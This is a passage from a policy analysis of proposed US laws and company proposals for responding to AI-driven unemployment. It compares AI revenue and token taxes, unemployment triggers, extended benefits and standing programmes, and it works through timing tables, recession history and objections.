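These rates apply while U-4, a measure of unemployment, is at or below 5%. When it is higher, formulas in the bill raise both rates.

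In a New York Times interview excerpted on TaxProf Blog, Casar said the bill uses two measures so that companies can't escape the tax by redefining a token. A company would owe 3% of its revenue or 2% of its tokens' market value, whichever is larger. A company that sells its tokens at the market price would therefore always pay on revenue. The token measure would apply only when the tokens are worth more than one and a half times the revenue. For example, if a customer paid $20 a month for a chatbot and used tokens worth $40 at market prices, the company would owe 80 cents on the tokens instead of 60 cents on the revenue.

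U-4 is a better indicator for this purpose than the headline unemployment rate. It also counts discouraged workers, who want a job and looked for one in the past year but stopped because they think there is none for them. In the earlier example, AI displaced three people in a labour force of 62. The headline rate would be 9.4% (5.8 out of 62) if all three kept looking, but 4.7% (2.8 out of 59) if they all gave up. U-4 would be 9.4% in both cases, as long as those who gave up counted as discouraged. But after a year without looking they would drop out of U-4 too, so it works better for a sudden loss of jobs than for a long decline.

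#### What the tax could pay for

The money would go to a new Work Protection Administration in the Labor Department. States, cities, tribes, schools and non-profits would compete for grants to hire people in 17 fields, including child care, health, housing and infrastructure. The jobs would have to be full-time, with health insurance comparable to that of federal employees and at least 12 weeks of paid family and medical leave. Up to a fifth of the money could pay for training.

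Jobs like these are expensive. Suppose each costs $60,000 a year and the taxed companies have $100 billion a year in AI revenue. A 3% tax on that revenue would pay for 50,000 jobs. One percentage point of unemployment is about 1.7 million people, and hiring all of them would cost $102 billion a year, more than the companies' entire AI revenue. If AI revenue were $2 trillion, a tax of about 5% would cover the cost.

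So the programme could offset mass unemployment only if AI companies were earning enormous sums, which is the situation its sponsors fear. The computer scientist Serena Booth similarly argues in Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) that the tax will raise little if the industry is wrong about job loss. That is only partly true, because AI revenue could also grow for years while AI mostly helps people do their jobs. The tax would then raise a lot of money with few displaced workers to spend it on.

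The bill also gives priority to permanent jobs, but it funds them with a tax whose rate falls when unemployment falls. A city that hired 200 carers in a slump might lose much of the money for them in the recovery, unless AI revenue had grown enough to make up for the lower rate.

The first money would be slow to arrive, because the tax covers transactions only from one year after the bill becomes law, and the Labor Department would then have to collect applications and choose among them. The bill lets the Treasury suspend or adjust the tax in an extraordinary national emergency. Mass unemployment could well count as one, so an administration that disliked the tax might be able to stop it when the programme most needed the money, without a vote in Congress.

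Casar's bill mostly doesn't require the government to determine why people lost their jobs. The exception is for open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. When a company runs one, there may be no seller to tax, so the company itself pays, but only if it uses the model to reduce workforce costs. An insurer could say that it had installed the model to answer claims faster, and the Treasury would have to work out whether that was true.

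### An instruction to federal agencies

Axios' *Schatz plots AI jobs bills* (2026) reported in February that Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii planned to introduce two bills in the coming months. One would trigger an automatic response across the federal government if unemployment exceeded 5.5% for two quarters. Regulators, policymakers and managers of federal grants and loans would then have to prioritize the effects of their decisions on employment.

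A false alarm would cost little under this plan because the plan redirects existing money and effort. A highway programme, for example, might choose the repairs that employ the most people. But the plan would do little for someone who has just lost a job and has rent to pay. Axios mentions no condition for ending the response, which matters less for an instruction like this than for a benefit.

Schatz's other bill provided more money and had no trigger. It would tax the revenues of AI companies at rates that rise with their size or income, and companies could not deduct the tax from their taxable profits. The proceeds would pay for retraining, with a living stipend and health benefits, and would subsidise state and local governments that hire displaced workers. If this bill had included the 5.5% trigger, it would have resembled Casar's plan.

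### Longer unemployment benefits

Senator Ron Wyden's Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act builds on unemployment insurance, so it needs the fewest new mechanisms. Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, released it on 23 October 2026 with Chuck Schumer, Michael Bennet and Elizabeth Warren. News outlets reported that the senators had introduced the bill, but the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026) calls it draft legislation, and the published text has no bill number.

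Blake (2026), in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*, reports that benefits could last 52 weeks once unemployment reached 8.5%, but does not specify whose unemployment rate counts. The bill, the U.S. Senate's *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026), would amend Extended Benefits, the existing trigger programme, and has a section on what happens when a state leaves an extended benefit period. This suggests that each state's own rate would be the trigger, as it mostly is now.

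It is unclear whether the 52 weeks include the 26 regular weeks. CBS News describes the change as a doubling, from 26 weeks to 52. But the bill-tracking site Legistrack summarises a similar set of tiers in which the extra weeks rise from 13 to 26, 39 and finally 52, which would bring the total to 78.

In states that have adopted every optional test, the existing programme already adds 20 weeks when unemployment reaches 8%, for a total of 46. At the draft's top tier, workers there would gain only six weeks if its maximum is 52 weeks in all, but 32 if it is 78.

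#### Changes that need no trigger

Much of the draft would help workers at any unemployment rate. Every state would have to offer at least 26 weeks of regular benefits, more than twice Florida's present limit. A worker's weekly benefit would be at least 75% of their average weekly earnings in their best recent quarter, up to the state's maximum. That maximum would have to be at least two-thirds of the state's average weekly wage.

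In a state where the average wage is $1,200 a week, the maximum weekly benefit could not be below $800, so someone who earned $13,000 in their best quarter, or $1,000 a week, would get $750. Many states now aim to replace about half of earnings, which would be $500.

The draft also fixes some of the faults that made Extended Benefits unreliable. The federal government would pay the full cost, so states would have less reason to reject or repeal the more sensitive tests. People with benefits left when their state's unemployment rate fell would get a transition, unlike the Californians who lost their benefits in 2012. The draft would exempt the extra weeks of benefits from automatic budget cuts.

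A jobseeker's allowance would cover people outside the regular system, including gig workers. An earlier version of the bill, summarised by Senator Bennet (2025), also extended the allowance to people entering the labour force for the first time. They matter because the clearest sign of an AI effect so far is that firms have hired fewer young people in exposed occupations. A graduate who can't find a first job has no earnings record and so usually can't claim regular unemployment insurance, however long the benefits last.

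Only one main part of Wyden's plan depends on why a worker lost their job. It would pay "Transition Wages" to workers displaced by AI while they study or retrain. Officials would face the familiar difficulty of proving that AI was the cause, but workers they wrongly turned away could still claim ordinary benefits.

None of these changes could start at once. States would have until January 2028 to meet the new standards for regular benefits, which gives them time to rewrite their software. Wyden also published a separate bill to tax data centre operators, partly to pay for help to workers. One advantage of keeping the tax separate is that a later Congress could repeal it without touching the benefits.

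### The AI Dividend and the companies' proposals

Alex Bores, a New York state assemblyman who ran for Congress in 2026, proposed an AI Dividend that would pay Americans a share of AI's gains in cash if the technology displaced workers on a large scale. An advantage of paying the public at large, rather than only displaced workers, is that nobody has to prove why they lost a job or even that they had one. But each person would get less. If $100 billion a year were divided equally among roughly 265 million American adults, each would get less than $400, compared with about $13,000 each if it were divided among 7.7 million people who had lost their jobs.

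Casar told the Times that a small universal income would be "dystopic" because Americans want to work. He also compared offering people only job training to giving swimming lessons on the Titanic.

Anthropic sorts its proposals into three tiers, so that governments do more as conditions get worse. One tier begins at 10% unemployment. In a list of ideas published in October 2025, the company suggested training grants for almost any scenario. For moderate disruption, it suggested assistance modelled on the programme for workers hurt by trade, and possibly taxes on computing or tokens. For severe disruption, it suggested national wealth funds with stakes in AI.

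OpenAI proposed "adaptive safety nets" in an April 2026 paper on industrial policy. The government would measure how AI was affecting work and wages, and set thresholds in advance. Once the figures passed those thresholds, people would automatically get help such as longer unemployment benefits, wage insurance or cash, and the help would phase out as conditions stabilised. The design is close to one of Skladany's adaptive laws, but OpenAI doesn't specify the thresholds.

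Both companies have a stake in how governments respond to job loss. A proposal that takes effect at 10% unemployment, or at a threshold nobody has chosen, lets a company appear responsible now while postponing any tax. It might also weaken support for stricter measures, such as limits on what the company can sell. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic answered when asked whether it supports the AI taxes now before Congress.

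But the companies' leaders have also suggested measures that would cost them money. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has floated a 3% tax on revenue from the use of AI models, the same as the lowest revenue rate in Casar's bill, and admitted that such a tax was against his economic interest. OpenAI's Sam Altman met Bernie Sanders in June and agreed that the public should have a stake in AI companies. Legislators can test how serious such offers are by asking each company to name a threshold and a tax rate and to support a particular bill.

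### Programmes without a trigger

Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona introduced the Make AI Work for Americans Act on 24 September 2026. It would create the AI Horizon Fund, a permanent trust fund for workers, jobseekers and communities (Kelly, *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share*, 2026). The largest technology companies would pay new taxes on AI and digital advertising to finance worker programmes and higher unemployment benefits (Bramwell, *Tech Taxes Would Drive Sen. Mark Kelly's Labor-Focused 'AI Horizon Fund'*, 2026).

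Senator Mark Kelly's *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026) collects statements from the bill's supporters. Jason Goldman, a former White House official, recalls that internet policy came years after the consequences and wants protection in place before the disruption. Erika McEntarfer, whom President Trump dismissed as head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics in 2025, welcomes that the bill covers people starting their careers as well as those displaced mid-career. Both arguments are easier to make for a fund that already exists than for one that starts only when a statistic reaches a set level.

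The main advantage of a standing programme is that it doesn't need an alarm to start it. Its staff and software are in use every day, so officials find problems with them before a crisis. It can also grow without a trigger. Unemployment insurance, for example, expands when more people lose their jobs and claim it. This makes it an **automatic stabiliser**, a tax or benefit that changes with the economy without a new vote. A trigger is needed only for changes that a standing rule can't make, such as paying benefits for longer.

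Senator Chris Van Hollen's Ready to Work Act would create paid, federally backed jobs for the long-term unemployed, who number about two million, according to *Van Hollen Bill Would Create Federally Backed Jobs For Long-Term Unemployed Workers* (Brown, 2026). Eligibility under this standing rule would depend on how long each person had been out of work, so job losses would not have to show up in national statistics before people could get help. A translator who had been out of work long enough could qualify while national unemployment was 4%, and if AI displaced a million translators, all of them could qualify the same way.

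The Economic Policy Institute likewise wants a stronger safety net for people who lose a job for any reason. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* argues that uncertainty about AI is no excuse for failing to help workers today. If the expected displacement never came, the money spent on that help would still have benefited people who lost their jobs for other reasons.

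Standing programmes have drawbacks that a trigger avoids. Taxpayers or companies pay for them every year, even when AI displaces hardly anyone, and the people running a retraining fund have to guess which skills will be worth teaching. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth also argues that sweeping displacement would require policies other than unemployment insurance. A programme sized for years with little displacement may need a trigger to expand it when many people lose their jobs.

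### When each plan would start

Suppose unemployment is steady at 4.5% and then rises by 0.3 points a month. After *n* months it is

*4.5 + 0.3n*

percent. The next table shows when each condition would be met if the labour force stayed at 170 million and every state followed the national path. The Bureau of Labor Statistics normally publishes national figures early in the following month, and state figures about two weeks later.

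| Event | Month of the data | Unemployment that month | When officials know | Extra people unemployed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casar's tax rate starts to rise | 1 or 2 | 4.8% or 5.1% | Early in month 2 or 3 | 0.5 to 1 million |
| Sahm rule fires | 3 | 5.4% | Early in month 4 | 1.5 million |
| Existing Extended Benefits start, where states use the 6.5% test | 8 | 6.9% | Late in month 9 | 4.1 million |
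| Schatz's condition is met | 9 | 7.2% | Early in month 10 | 4.6 million |
| Wyden's 8.5% is passed | 14 | 8.7% | Late in month 15 | 7.1 million |
| Anthropic's 10% tier is reached | 19 | 10.2% | Early in month 20 | 9.7 million |

Casar's entry is a range because U-4 is usually a few tenths of a point above the headline rate. His bill would also take longer to create jobs than the table suggests, because after the tax rate rises in month 2, companies still have to pay the tax and officials have to award the grants.

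Schatz's condition is met after nine months, although unemployment passes 5.5% in the fourth month. The first quarter averages only 5.1%, so the two quarters that count are the second and third. If the rise began in the middle of a calendar quarter, the condition could be met a month earlier or later. If Wyden's draft uses a three-month average, as some existing tests do, that average would reach 8.5% in month 15 instead of month 14.

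A worker who loses a job in month 1 and gets 26 weeks of benefits will run out in month 7, when unemployment is 6.6%. In states that use the 6.5% test, the existing programme starts about two months later. In other states it may not start at all. The longest benefits in Wyden's draft would start about eight months after this worker's benefits ended, so the draft's lower tiers matter more to the first people displaced than the widely reported 8.5% tier.

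To avoid any gap on this path, a state would need to act on the figures for month 5, which come out late in month 6. Those figures put the three-month average at 5.7%. A threshold much above that would leave the first people who lose their jobs without benefits for a while, even if their state pays as soon as the published figures reach the threshold.

High thresholds do least harm when job loss is very sudden, because unemployment then reaches them soon after it reaches lower ones. If unemployment rose by a point a month, it would reach 8.5% in month 4 and pass 10% in month 6, while most of the newly unemployed still had regular benefits. If it rose by a tenth of a point a month, it would take 40 months to reach 8.5% and 55 to reach 10%.

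### Ordinary recessions and high thresholds

All the numerical thresholds in these proposals have been crossed in recessions that had nothing to do with AI. The table uses national unemployment rates.

| Recession | Peak unemployment | Above 5.5% for two quarters | Above 8.5% | 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990–91 | 7.8% | Yes | No | No |
| 2001 | 6.3% | Yes | No | No |
| 2007–09 | 10.0% | Yes | Yes | For one month |
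| 2020 | 14.8% | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Schatz's response would have started in all four recessions, and after 2008 it would have stayed on for about six years. Wyden's longest benefits would have started in two. It is fair to object that a law that claims to deal only with AI would also take effect in recessions AI didn't cause. The objection matters less for longer benefits, which are useful in any recession. Extra taxes on AI are harder to justify, because AI companies would pay for unemployment they hadn't caused.

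Raising the threshold would prevent most of these false alarms, but the law would also miss a great deal of displacement. Unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026. About 7.7 million more people would have to be looking for work for the rate to reach 8.5%, and about 10.2 million more for it to reach 10%. If AI displaced five million office workers and all of them kept looking for work, unemployment would rise to only about 6.9%. If some of them gave up or took worse jobs, it would be lower still.

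A single threshold of 10% is therefore much too high for a first response to AI job loss, although it may be reasonable for drastic measures such as a national wealth fund. A series of rising thresholds is better. Casar's bill and Wyden's draft both use one, and so does Anthropic's framework, though its lower tiers would need to start early enough. OpenAI's proposal can't be judged on this point until someone supplies the numbers.

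### Objections to taxing AI

One argument for taxing AI is that job loss could reduce government revenue just as more people need help. Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, argues that the AI boom benefits from favourable tax rules and contributes little public revenue, and that the tax base will shrink if AI causes job loss. Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* cites a worst-case estimate from the Windfall Trust that displacement could reduce tax revenue in developed countries by 15%.

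Ramzanali's list runs from water fees for data centres to a tax on windfall profits and public ownership. Sanders's U.S. Senate bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, goes furthest. It treats AI as a public resource built on people's books, art and conversations. It would impose a one-time 50% tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI and give Americans a share of those companies, Osmonbekov reports. The bill has no unemployment trigger.

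Economists usually object to taxing things that businesses use in production. Suppose a firm pays $100 for AI that saves it $102. A 3% tax raises the price to $103, so the firm stops using the AI. The economy loses the $2 gain and the government collects nothing. If the government instead taxes profits at 21%, it takes 42 cents of the $2 and the firm keeps using the AI. The loss from a tax on AI is small at a low rate but grows as the rate rises, and Casar's bill would raise the rate when the economy is already weak.

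Elena Patel and Tracy Gordon of Brookings think a tax specifically on AI would slow adoption and still do much less than its supporters hope, according to Leddy in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*. They would rather tax capital income more heavily across the board, because that income is already taxed less than wages and is likely to grow with AI. The Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy, a left-leaning think tank, also prefers broad reform. It would tax great fortunes made from AI as they grow or when heirs receive them, and give spending on machines roughly the same tax treatment as spending on workers.

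Casar answers that corporate profits may have nothing to do with AI, whereas a tax on AI raises more money as companies use more of it. This is a reasonable argument for matching the tax to the problem. But a government that needs money in a slump can also borrow it, as the United States did in 2009 and 2020, and decide later which tax should repay the debt.

#### Whether the tax would save jobs

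Casar argued in The American Prospect that the tax would slow job loss as well as pay for new work. The sponsors are right that the tax system favours automation. An American employer pays 7.65% in Social Security and Medicare taxes on most wages and has no equivalent tax on software.

In the earlier 20-step example, a person costs 100 per job and AI costs 10. The payroll tax on the person is 7.65. Casar's lowest rate, 3%, would add a tax of 0.30 on the AI, which would offset about 4% of the AI's tax advantage. By the time the firm is ready to dismiss its checker, the AI's work costs about 32 per job, including the damage from mistakes. A tax would have to add 68 to the AI's price of 10, a rate of 680%, before the firm went back to paying a person. Casar's tax might raise useful money, but it would save very few jobs of this kind.

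#### A tax that rises in a slump

Governments usually try to tax less and spend more when unemployment is rising. A tax that rises at the same time could make a recession worse, especially for firms that rely on AI and are already short of customers.

The effect on total spending depends on how quickly the government pays out the money it collects. If it takes an extra $3 billion from AI companies and immediately pays it to people who had no income, total spending probably rises, because those people will spend nearly all of it. Casar's bill would collect the tax before paying the wages. Congress could reverse the order by letting the new fund borrow at the start of a slump and repay the loan once unemployment had fallen. Wyden's draft has less of this problem, since the federal government would pay for the extra weeks whether or not the data centre tax passes.

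#### Objections from the right

The Tax Foundation opposes an AI excise tax and thinks it is misguided to design policy as if massive disruption were imminent. It attributes little of the weak job market for new graduates to AI. This objection is strong against a permanent tax but weaker against a conditional benefit, which assumes only that disruption is possible. It partly applies to Casar's bill, because the 2% and 3% rates would take effect even without job loss.

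The Cato Institute (2026) argues that workers can be better off even if a larger share of income goes to the owners of machines, as long as wages keep growing. Cato's Scott Lincicome warned in August that blocking data centres would send the business abroad. The Tax Foundation worries that Wyden's proposal to end some data centre tax breaks would do the same, and it would rather tax the profits the centres produce.

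These camps partly agree. Lincicome would start by ending subsidies for data centres, because companies would build them anyway. Wyden wants to end several federal tax breaks for them. They disagree about adding a new tax, but a Congress that needs money for longer benefits could start by ending the subsidies they both oppose.

### Outside the United States

Governments elsewhere are discussing taxes on AI, but Bloomberg Government finds that they too have trouble defining what to tax. Numerical triggers tied to AI job loss are mainly an American idea so far, perhaps partly because many European countries already have more generous standing benefits and programs that pay people to work shorter hours when business is slow.

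Spain has a conditional law that could apply to AI with few changes. Its 2021 labour reform lets the cabinet activate the RED Mechanism for a general downturn or for a single sector going through permanent change. Firms can then reduce hours or suspend contracts instead of dismissing people. The workers receive benefits and can retrain for other work. The government first used the mechanism in 2022, for travel agencies.

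The sector version suits AI better than any trigger based on national unemployment. If translation agencies lost most of their work in a year, the cabinet could help their staff even while unemployment elsewhere was falling. But the law leaves that decision to the cabinet, which could choose to wait. And suspending a translator's contract makes sense only if the agency will need that translator again or the retraining leads to another job.

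### Congress after the November elections

Democrats won control of the next Congress in November 2026, which improves these bills' chances of getting a hearing much more than their chances of becoming law. Wyden is in line to lead the Finance Committee, where tax and unemployment insurance bills start, and Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, already sponsors Wyden's draft. Casar's bill had four sponsors by late August, all Democrats. Like the bills on data, it will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it first.

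Democrats would still need Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate. A special budget procedure lets the Senate pass many tax and spending measures with a simple majority, and much of Casar's and Wyden's plans might qualify. The president would still have to sign them unless two-thirds of each chamber voted to override a veto, and Donald Trump's term runs until January 2029.

The administration is moving in another direction on unemployment benefits, with a proposed federal rule that would make claimants search for more jobs each week, according to CBS News' *Trump administration proposes stricter work search rules to qualify for unemployment benefits*. The rule might make sense for people in occupations with many vacancies, but it would also make people apply for more jobs when their whole occupation had been automated and had no openings left.

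Democrats also disagree among themselves about what to pass. Casar wants public jobs, Sanders wants public ownership, Wyden wants longer benefits and Kelly wants a standing fund. Wyden's proposal is probably the easiest to bring before the whole Senate, because the programme exists and senators have voted to extend it in every recent recession. But Republicans who supported those extensions did so when unemployment was already high, and would now have to vote for one with unemployment at 4%.

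Bills to collect better data have the best prospects. They have sponsors in both parties and cost little. At the July hearing that Roll Call covered, experts told senators that the largest effect of AI might be to change the tasks people do at work, without mass unemployment. Senators who doubt that a wave of job loss is coming can still support collecting data to find out. GovAI sees the data bills as first steps and wants Congress to plan for more drastic outcomes as well. For the next two years, the states may have more room than Congress to try trigger laws, since they set many of the rules for unemployment insurance and do not need the president's signature.
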